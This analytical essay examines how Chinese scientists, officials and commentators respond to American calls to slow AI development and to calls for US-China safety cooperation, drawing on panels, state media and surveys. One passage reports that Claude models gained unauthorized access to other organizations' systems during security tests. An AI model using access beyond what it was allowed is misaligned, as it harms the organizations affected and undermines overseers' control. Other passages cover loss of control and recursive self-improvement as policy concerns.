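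Zeng was speaking on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted at the US Capitol on April 29, 2026. He and Xue joined by video from Beijing. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a transcript.

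Xue told the audience that they should first change "the inaccurate narrative that U.S. and China are engaged in an AI race". He accepted that many leading companies came from those two countries, but said a disruptive invention could change that, as had happened in other industries. He preferred to describe a global contest to build the best model that was also safe and reliable. Such a contest would still involve plenty of rivalry, and a company can compete in a global race and a national one at the same time.

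He then proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries could work together despite their rivalry. AI safety was an obvious one, he said, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". According to an account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue directs, the countries could recognize each other's safety standards and share systems for monitoring risks. Xue also wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI. Like Liu, he found it frightening to imagine a few countries and companies with the most powerful tools and nothing for everyone else.

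The invitation was controversial before anybody had spoken. Fox News pointed out that Xue chaired an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, and that Zeng had ties to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The Washington Post called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

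Bessent's reply is about who should write the standards. He rules out Xue's suggestion of writing them jointly, but his reply doesn't show that American standards could keep a Chinese system under control. Two weeks later, Sanders took up the scientists' proposal in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, asking Trump and Xi to let leading scientists share technical information and draw up red lines.

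### Whether exclusion removes a necessary partner

The scientists' argument for cooperation can also be used against containment. Even if American companies made their own systems perfectly safe, an accident in a Chinese lab could still harm them, so they need Chinese developers to take precautions too. If the US government treats those developers and their scientific advisers as enemies, it loses the help of the people best placed to persuade Chinese labs to be careful, and it learns less about what the labs are building.

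In June 2026 Wired reported that Chinese experts feared a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. The comparison fits the argument for cooperation, because fallout from the Soviet reactor reached many countries that had no part in running it. But supporters of containment can also use it, because Soviet authorities at first hid the accident from their own people and from foreign governments, and Amodei worries that an unaccountable state will control a dangerous technology.

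Containment advocates agree that loss of control would harm everyone, but they reach a different conclusion for two reasons. They argue that fewer chips will make Chinese systems weaker, so a serious accident there will come later and give everyone more time. They also argue that these scientists do not decide what China does. A professor can sign a promise about red lines but cannot make the army or a company keep it. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears a related argument from people interested in AI safety: America cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The seven scientists' views show that influential people in China want more caution, but not that Beijing would slow down.

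American restrictions have affected some of the scientists' institutions. Huang signed the red lines in 2024, and the United States has since put the academy he chairs on the Entity List. Singer and colleagues thought this could make contact with China's safety organizations harder, and noted that Congress was also considering limits on joint AI research. The Entity List restricts exports but does not forbid scientists to meet, and the Shanghai and London dialogues both took place after the listing, with chip controls in force. The Venice signatories had asked for safety cooperation to be "distinct from broader geostrategic competition", but did not ask governments to end that competition or lift export controls. Containment has therefore made cooperation harder without preventing it, and someone could consistently support both the scientists' program and some of the chip controls.

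### How much influence they have in Beijing

Several of these scientists hold official positions. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the committee that Fox News mentioned. In 2021 the committee issued ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Critics sometimes dismiss what Xue and Zeng say because they hold such posts. The posts do make it harder for the two men to contradict the party, but they also give them a way to reach officials.

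Their most visible achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading safety experts, including Yao, Xue and Zeng, helped build. It debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Singer and colleagues consider it a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks. In its founding proposals, the association asked for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival.

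However, in mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at the association, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year. The association did not test models itself, although some of its member organizations did, and its website existed only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably supported it largely to gain a place in international discussions.

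There are also signs that these scientists have influence in China. In July 2024 the party leadership set a goal to create a system for supervising AI safety. The following April the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. Its official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for risk warnings and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed that session, warned three months later that AI systems might improve themselves until people lost control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The association hosted the first main session on AI safety at the World AI Conference that summer. A Chinese industry alliance also published voluntary safety commitments similar to an international set, and 17 companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. China's national AI safety standards now cover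 loss of control, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

It is hard to know how much of this the scientists caused. Officials had their own reasons to want tight control over AI, beginning with censorship, and could have picked up the language of catastrophic risk from foreign summits or their own engineers. Singer and colleagues saw the association's backers as a minority in a policy community still focused on growth, and found that the backers' international work had not yet led to rigorous safety tests of Chinese frontier models.

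On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, published an article warning of a possible "intelligence explosion". It described AI that develops goals at odds with human expectations and threatens human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Much of the warning closely resembles Andrew Yao's views, but the article did not call for slowing down AI development.

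## Advisers and commentators who put development first or call safety a pretext

The *Qiushi* article of November 16, 2026 warned about human survival but did not call for a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen, a computer scientist who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said he thought China should not slow down because "development is paramount."

Chinese critics of Amodei's proposals argue that China should not slow its AI development, regardless of who asks or why. They also argue, often at the same time, that Americans who appeal to safety are really protecting their companies or their country. Neither claim depends on the other. Someone who thinks Amodei is sincere may still believe that China needs AI too much to wait, and someone who thinks he is protecting Anthropic's sales may still want everyone to slow down because the danger he warns of could be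 real.

### The Hong Kong forum

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Xinhua quoted Harry Shum, the host university's council chairman, as saying that the question about AI had changed from what it can do to what it should do. He wanted broad principles turned into clear laws, responsibilities and standards. Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, asked for rules that balance innovation with the public interest. A *People's Daily* report, published in Legal Daily as *2026 International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance Held in Hong Kong* (2026), lists two main dialogues and four smaller sessions. Neither report mentions Amodei or a slowdown.

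The South China Morning Post covered that dispute on December 3. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) both retell its report. Much of the panel's discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The panelists agreed that the industry was already dealing with it.

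Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He opposed restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another" and thought regulators should focus on making AI systems trustworthy. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

That exception could be broad. The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024 also concern systems that improve themselves without human approval, and so does the speed limit Amodei proposed in November. Gao would restrict particular systems, whereas Amodei would make companies wait before using any much stronger model to build the next one. To apply Gao's test, a regulator would first have to define a design limit. In September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models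 had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, as Chen (2026) recounts in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. If those models exceeded their design limits, Gao's exception already covers some American models.

Gong Ke, who heads the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. His reference to vested interests partly makes the argument that safety is a pretext. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also wanted the law to require companies to report incidents.

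Amodei used the same comparison with aviation in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to argue for mandatory testing by outside auditors and government power to block a dangerous model. The comparison supports his argument at least as well as Gong's, because a regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, however much airlines want it. Evidence and market forces can also conflict when customers are eager to buy a model that has done badly in safety tests.

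The most cautious speaker was the moderator, Xue Lan, who had signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. He warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. This is a problem for Gao's approach, because regulators cannot restrict only the systems that will exceed their design if nobody can identify them beforehand. Neither Kanchwala nor Faisal reports that Xue or anyone else on the panel endorsed a slowdown.

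Gong has heard the case for alarm in person. According to Tsinghua University, he appeared at the 2025 forum in the same series in a session with Stuart Russell, who called current models "increasingly unpredictable and difficult to verify".

The panelists also wanted the United States and China to cooperate. After Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Gong said they should now agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each side must report. But Kanchwala mentions no sign that Bessent discussed the subject again with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, when Asian and Pacific governments gathered in Shenzhen in November. Gao wanted cooperation because it would speed up AI progress, while Andrew Yao wants it for a different reason.

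Stan (2026) reports in *'Speed up their pace'* that Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, had also argued for speed in September, saying that Chinese labs could not yet perceive the risks American labs were reporting and should build faster. Moonshot's technicians had said something similar about their own models, and an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise. But the premise only weakly supports his conclusion. If dangerous behavior appears only in stronger models, building faster brings Chinese labs to it sooner and leaves them less time to learn from the American reports.

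### What the ministries said

On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. When a reporter asked about it two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The exchange is reported in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

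Other writers have read more into this reply. A *Fortune* article, reposted as ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), cites it as evidence that Xi had rejected a slowdown, although Guo did not mention speed in the quoted remarks. Faisal writes that the ministry accused the Americans of trying to preserve their technological supremacy. Guo may think so, but in the quoted remarks he complained about the effect of such talk and did not accuse Amodei of a hidden motive.

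Reports disagree about whether the commerce ministry responded to the essay. Stan, citing a Global Times report of September 14, says the ministry called it "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. According to the Associated Press, the ministry was responding to an advisory in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. The ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It may have answered both the essay and the advisory, but the Associated Press and two other Global Times articles, from September 14 and 16, name only the foreign ministry as replying to the essay. The commerce ministry's reply to the essay is therefore less certain than its reply to the advisory.

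The official position is also compatible with fear of AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

### Who calls safety a pretext

State media made the accusation that Guo had not. A Global Times editorial on September 13 called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Over the next five days, the paper's reporters quoted at least eleven Chinese experts in four articles: the report on Amodei's "China-targeted AI curbs", Chen's article, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), and *GT Economic Investigates* (2026).

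| Speaker | Post or field | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang Ligang | Telecom and technology policy commentator | Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back |
| Liu Shaoshan | Director of embodied AI (AI for robots), Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society | Making AI sound dangerous raises an AI company's political importance and its value |
| Xiao Qian | Vice dean, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Anthropic wants protection from Chinese open models |
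| Xin Qiang | Deputy director, Center for American Studies, Fudan | Worry about China is pushing safety aside in Washington |
| Zhang Xiaorong | Director, Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute, Beijing | The leading companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers |
| Liu Dian | Associate researcher, China Institute, Fudan | Tests and audits slow newcomers more than established companies |
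| Wang Peng | Associate research fellow, Beijing Academy of Social Sciences | The fight is over who writes the industry's rules |
| Liang Huaixin | National security researcher, University of International Business and Economics | Safety language covers a desire for technological hegemony |
| Ma Jihua | Telecom industry analyst | American companies want others to slow down while they keep running |
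| Li Yong | Senior research fellow, China Association of International Trade | The slowdown is a face-saving excuse for investments that have not produced an overwhelming lead |
| Zhou Mi | Senior research fellow, Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation | Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others |

Only Liu Shaoshan works in AI research. The others mostly study telecoms, trade, American politics or policy, which helps them judge what a company or government stands to gain but gives them no special knowledge of whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Liu, who used to work with Amodei, also said that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.

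Xiao, too, believes the risks are real, but also thinks Amodei is using them to protect his company. In May, before Trump's visit to China, Xiao (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse threatened both countries. Xiao also warned that in a crisis a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and had seen experts from both countries express similar worries in unofficial dialogues.

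Some Americans make the same accusation. Global Times quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that what Amodei advocates would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. It also quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor.

### The evidence for a commercial motive

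One day before Amodei's essay was published, news came out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong suggested that the call for a slowdown could help Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership.

The Global Times investigation adds that Anthropic was not acting like a company that wanted to slow down. It had agreed to buy $35 billion of computing power from Lambda and $45 billion from Nscale, to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, and to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days before Altman endorsed the slowdown.

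These purchases are weaker evidence than they look. Amodei had not promised to stop training models, and he thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A company that believed this would keep buying chips, and would want its competitors to accept the same limits before it slowed down much.

On September 16, Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down." Faisal reports that Amodei revealed in his November 30 essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its model weights, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed down too, "at a real competitive cost". If both men described their companies accurately, Ma was wrong. But Anthropic's delay is only modest evidence of sincerity, because six weeks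 is not long and a company about to go public has other reasons to fix its security.

State newspapers had questioned Anthropic's motives well before the September essay. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), reporters at Science and Technology Daily saw three commercial aims in the company's May policy paper: making Chinese models look like copies of American ones, getting the government to weaken Anthropic's rivals, and winning more customers abroad. They pointed out that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

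Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models, and restrictions on Chinese labs would help it. But it was open about the third aim in the May paper, where it asked Washington to promote American AI around the world. Amodei was also open about seeking a national advantage when he wrote in September that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly". Calling safety a pretext for these aims misses his argument that an American lead is necessary for safety. His critics would do better to attack that claim directly.

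Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute came closer to doing so, without accusing anyone of bad faith. She told the Associated Press that the obvious question from Beijing's point of view was what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China the most advanced chips. Amodei argues that Beijing will have more reason to cooperate when it is well behind. Xiang called combining the two contradictory. Rival states often negotiate while trying to gain an advantage, so it isn't a contradiction, but China would be helping with a plan designed to keep it behind.

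Qi's experts extended the pretext argument to both sides of the American debate. Amodei wanted a slowdown, while Speaker of the House Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Bessent worried about losing ground to China. Li and Ma saw both positions as attempts to preserve American dominance. They are right that both camps want America to stay ahead. But if they treat calls for speed and calls for restraint as proof of the same hidden purpose, it is hard to see what an American could say about AI that would count against their theory.

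### A more careful version from Fudan

The best commentary of this kind, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), appeared three months before the September essay. Yao Xu and Guo Borui wrote it about Amodei's June essay. They argued that safety claims and commercial interests "can reinforce each other", so they did not have to show that Amodei was lying.

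They described two ways this could happen. First, investors can put a price on a reputation for safety. Second, Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a law requiring everyone to test would cost it little, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would have to find new money and chips. Liu Dian later made the same point to Global Times. It is a good objection to badly designed rules, whatever Amodei believes. However, a rule can protect both the public and established companies, as drug trials do when they keep dangerous drugs and small companies out of the market.

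The two Fudan writers also thought Amodei was adopting the Trump administration's language about national security to try to repair relations after Anthropic had quarreled with it. They cited his proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use, which left the US military free to use them abroad. They pointed out that the approach had not helped the company. The day after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

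This explanation fits some of Amodei's conduct poorly. He publicly attacked Trump's decision to allow H200 sales, which was unlikely to win the administration's favor. Yao and Guo themselves wrote that his geopolitical position was in "fundamental conflict" with Anthropic's need to sell its models worldwide. The ownership ban turned away paying customers, and the company's statements about China helped drive out at least one researcher, Yao Shunyu. A purely commercial explanation has to account for these disadvantages. Amodei might have expected larger gains elsewhere, but he might also believe what he writes.

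### From interest to insincerity

The full pretext argument has three steps: Anthropic gains if Washington restricts Chinese AI, Amodei therefore warns of danger because of that gain, and so the danger is not real. The evidence for the first step is good. The second does not follow from it, because people often profit from things they believe, and some choose their work because of their beliefs. The third would not follow even if the second were true, because a danger can be real even when someone exaggerates it for profit.

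Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims against the views of people who have nothing to gain from Anthropic's success. Several of them, including Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, agree with him that advanced AI could escape human control. They do not support his claim that China must stay behind, which is the part of his argument that benefits Anthropic most directly. Readers who distrust Amodei therefore have more reason to doubt that claim than his warning about loss of control.

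The same caution applies to Amodei's Chinese critics. Chinese companies need American chips, and some of them learn from American models, so his proposals would hurt them. China's open models have also been very successful, making up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to a report cited by Global Times. Eric Xu urged Chinese labs to build faster, and his company, Huawei, sells them AI chips. The government wants to lead an international community of open-source developers, and state newspapers promote that ambition.

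China also issues security warnings that could help its own companies. In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called Claude Code a serious risk, saying it could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. The warning might steer programmers toward Chinese tools. But having an interest in a claim doesn't prove that the claim is a pretext, and that applies to this warning and Xu's advice as well. It makes more sense to check whether each claim is true.

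### Why Chinese analysts look for a business motive

Irene Zhang's account of the response to Liu Shengyu's post also helps explain why many Chinese readers misjudge Amodei. Readers who grew up expecting Americans in technology to be as practical about business as they are will look for a commercial reason when one of those Americans writes a hostile essay. It is less obvious to them that Amodei might really think democracies have to dominate AI. That explanation baffled the acquaintance Irene Zhang described it to in Seoul.

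Her explanation concerns people in the technology industry, and it may not hold for every commentator in Global Times, some of whom study American politics for a living. State media can also recognize that a Western AI company believes in its mission. On August 30, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, published an essay that attacked Anthropic but first praised its "astonishing technical capabilities". The account asked how "a company convinced that it was saving humanity" had come to stand for surveillance and hegemony.

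Irene Zhang thought the engineers with the most American contacts were starting to see only ideology, the opposite mistake from that of the commentators, who saw little but commerce. Both readings leave out the possibility that Amodei is afraid of the technology itself. Americans can make a similar mistake about China. Amodei, for example, writes of "CCP-associated projects" with little sign of considering that the people working on them might be thinking mainly about beating ByteDance.

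## How far public statements show what researchers believe

Most evidence about what Chinese AI researchers think comes from people who chose to speak or whom others chose to quote. Logogram wrote about Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because they are among China's most outspoken scientists on AI safety, which makes them a poor guide to how worried their colleagues are. Liu Shengyu's post has the same problem. It probably spread because nobody at a leading Chinese lab had been so blunt before.

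A speech or post shows that someone holds a position, or is at least willing to be seen holding it, but not how many others agree. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a compilation of public statements from both countries, found that only an influential minority of Chinese scholars had voiced concern about existential risk. The others may have disagreed, had no opinion or kept their concern to themselves.

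### Chinese coverage of four American essays

Calvin Duff instead looked at what Chinese readers are offered. During a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, Duff collected mainland Chinese coverage of four American essays and published the results in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). The essays were Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and his co-authors, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence.

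The study covers 61 sources, including posts by AI-focused accounts on the messaging app WeChat, articles in technology and financial media, and threads on Zhihu. Duff found more than 20 sources each for *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, 13 for *Situational Awareness* and 6 for *Superintelligence Strategy*. Some of the interest in Aschenbrenner came a year later, when his hedge fund did well. The article does not explain how Duff found or chose sources, so the sample may not be typical of Chinese coverage.

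Of the 61 sources, 85 percent took no position on the essay's content. Duff describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", and some examples fit that description. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant". A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car who are discussing where to eat while its front is over a cliff. But the 85 percent figure is better evidence of seriousness than of sympathy, because a writer who summarizes an essay without comment may think it is wrong.

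Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* probably reached over a million readers, but nobody knows how many of them work in AI.

Only 43 percent of the sources in this coverage mentioned competition between the United States and China, most of them in passing, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for *The Adolescence of Technology*. The samples are small, and 18 percent is only about four of twenty-odd sources. One likely reason for the difference is that the race drives the plot of *AI 2027*, whereas an editor can cut Amodei's passages on China and still have a coherent essay.

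Duff gives several examples of such editing:

- Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. It kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI.

- A Chinese headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities".

- An account that covers generative AI summarized Amodei's warning about the Chinese government as a general point about "misuse for seizing power".

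- AI Era published a timeline of *AI 2027* with everything about China removed.

### Who cut the passages, and why

An earlier study, which Duff cites, found the same pattern in nine Chinese items about *AI 2027* from the first days after its release in April 2025. It attributed the omissions mainly to self-censorship, in which writers leave things out for fear of losing their accounts or worse. Duff also doubts that the state ordered the cuts, because all four essays appear to be freely accessible in China and some Chinese sources openly discuss the passages on China.

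Some of the writers who kept the political material took precautions. One presented *AI 2027* as science fiction but retold it faithfully, including the parts about stolen models and Taiwan. Another wrote "East Big" instead of "China". The science fiction version had 24 views after two weeks, while the financial site Sina Finance and the state-owned outlet The Paper carried AI Era's version, which left out China.

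Duff offers a second explanation, that editors favored news about technology over geopolitics because readers wanted it. This could be why *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is largely about deterrence between the two countries, attracted so little coverage. But that subject is also politically sensitive, so self-censorship would explain the low coverage equally well. A third possibility is that the writers themselves found the geopolitics dull.

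Lack of interest is a reasonable explanation for a short summary that leaves out China. It doesn't explain well why the Wall Street News translation cut one paragraph from a very long essay that it published almost in full, since the cut saved readers little time. It also doesn't explain why the translation replaced "CCP" with a longer phrase. Caution seems more likely in both cases.

Chinese readers also showed plenty of interest in the geopolitics when they had somewhere to discuss it. A Zhihu thread about *AI 2027* drew more than 155,000 views within days, and many commenters complained that the scenario was biased against China. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by the commenter's figure, 28 percent of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants.

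Academics may avoid such material altogether. In July 2026 Nathan Labenz asked a Chinese professor with many papers on AI safety whether he and his colleagues read *AI 2027*. The professor said they didn't really, because it was "too political", and he thought its treatment of the United States and China might scare people off discussing it. Labenz, who recounts the conversation on Cognitive Revolution without naming the professor, also asked whether they compared estimates over lunch of how likely AI was to destroy humanity. They did not, and the professor seemed surprised that Americans did. His answers show that the subject is awkward in his circle, but he might still agree with the warnings in *AI 2027* about losing control.

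### Reading the warning without the accusation

These omissions may explain how Chinese readers can admire American writers on AI safety and be angry about the policies they support. This is an inference that neither study tested. Someone who knows *The Adolescence of Technology* only from the Wall Street News translation has read Amodei's fears about powerful AI but not the paragraph in which he names the Communist Party as a threat. When that reader later sees a headline about Amodei wanting to deny China chips, the demand seems mostly unrelated to the thoughtful essay. The reader may well conclude that Amodei is protecting his company or dislikes China.

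This explanation probably fits the general public better than researchers at the leading labs. Many of those researchers read English and follow the American discussion on X, and Chinese engineers were arguing about Amodei's export-control essay in their WeChat groups in early 2025. The researchers may have read everything he says about China and decided that he is right about the technology and wrong about their country. To find out, someone would have to ask them which version they had read and what they thought of each part.

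### Surveys of researchers and students

Nobody appears to have published a recent representative survey of what AI researchers in China think about extreme risks, a pause in development or rivalry with the United States. The two most relevant Chinese surveys are an old one that includes some researchers and a newer one of students.

Zeng Yi and a colleague ran the older survey from May to July 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses, about 29 percent of them (roughly 300) from AI scholars or developers. The organizers released the questionnaire publicly and shared it through WeChat, so respondents selected themselves. The organizers also invited 63 experts through professional bodies, including the academy that Huang Tiejun now chairs. In the survey, "strong AI" meant AI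 with abilities at or above human level in every respect.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024 through online forums open only to current students. Many researchers at Chinese labs are students or recent graduates of such universities, but most students there do not work on AI.

| Survey | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
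| Zeng and Sun | "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?" | 68% yes; 72% among the invited experts |
| Zeng and Sun | "Do you think Strong AI should be developed?" | 77% yes; 79% among the invited experts |
| Corvino and Li | Whether to pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% in favor, 43% against |
| Corvino and Li | Whether AI machines could eventually threaten the human race | 17% worried, 64% not worried |
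| Corvino and Li | "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" | 26% agreed, 61% disagreed |

In the 2021 results, at least 45 percent of respondents must have thought both that strong AI posed an existential risk and that people should develop it, assuming nearly everyone answered both questions. The risk question did not ask how likely a disaster was, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could have answered yes. People working in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk.

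The students were less supportive of a pause than US adults, 51 to 61 percent of whom supported similar proposals in 2023 polls. Corvino and Li report that Zeng's center also asked Chinese respondents about a pause, though these respondents were not a sample of researchers either. About 27 percent wanted a pause for models stronger than GPT-4, and another 6 percent wanted one for all research on large models, but 91 percent supported a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services.

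Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian countries may give the answers they think the state wants. The students answered anonymously but had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid. Large majorities supported government regulation and cooperation with the United States, both of which Beijing favors. But when the students ranked the risks of AI, they most often put surveillance or loss of privacy first. Other answers would have been safer in China, so at least some of the students seem to have said what they believed.

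### Why international surveys don't fill the gap

Three international projects surveyed AI researchers directly, but they say little about researchers in China.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019. Those with a first degree from China gave managing US-China rivalry an average score of 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those with one from the United States. The Chinese-educated group therefore seemed somewhat more concerned about the rivalry, but many people with Chinese degrees work abroad. On one question, too few respondents worked in China for Zhang and colleagues to report their answers separately.

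*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower and 39 percent chose faster. The regional comparison groups everyone with a first degree from Asia, combining China with countries such as India and Japan. That group expected human-level AI sooner than people educated in North America did, whereas Zeng and Sun thought their Chinese respondents expected it later than researchers elsewhere.

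*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 questionnaire responses from the summer of 2024. Of the 3,765 people who named the country they worked in, about 300 (8 percent) named China. But the questionnaire was only in English, and the paper analyzed worries by gender, employer and attitude rather than by country.

Survey results also depend heavily on wording. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities instead, and depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher could easily give that estimate and still name something else as their main worry. When the Moonshot technician told a visitor that he worried more about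 jobs than existential risk, he was also ranking his worries, so his answer doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

### Pressures on what people say

Without good surveys, it helps to know which way a statement is likely to be biased. That depends on its subject and audience.

Censorship discourages some kinds of pessimism about AI. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to Luddism. Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the debate in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". Loss of control over AI is a safer subject because Xi Jinping has raised it, and his approval may lead people to exaggerate their concern.

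Career incentives also affect what researchers say publicly. According to Cognitive Revolution, China has no equivalent of the independent American nonprofits that began AI safety research with money from a few wealthy donors. Most Chinese safety research comes from universities, where people depend on promotions and try not to seem strange. A Chinese professor who fears a catastrophe may therefore write a modest paper on reliability. An American at a safety nonprofit has an incentive to emphasize catastrophe, so the two countries' researchers may look further apart than they are.

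A Chinese engineer can win nationalist applause on Zhihu by attacking Anthropic but has good reason to be polite to an American visitor. Someone told Labenz that some people in China saw AI safety as a Western psychological operation to slow the country down, but he met nobody who seemed to believe this. Such people may be rare, or they may not share this view with an American podcaster.

Companies also want customers and chips. China Chatbot noted that the foreigners who toured the labs in the spring had a role in the companies' international marketing plans. Senior executives at a large technology company insisted to Labenz and other visitors that they cared about catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone make biological or nuclear weapons. They may well have meant it, but a company that wants to sell abroad has a strong reason to say so whatever its executives believe.

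Company statements about chip controls are especially hard to interpret. Graylin and colleagues found in July that Chinese labs still want more high-end chips. An executive who wants the controls lifted might call them useless, so that Washington sees no point in keeping them, or complain that they hurt, so that Washington agrees to trade them away. Anthropic treats complaints that the controls hurt as evidence that they work. Such complaints are better evidence than boasts that the controls have failed, because making them means admitting weakness, but they still come from people with something to gain.

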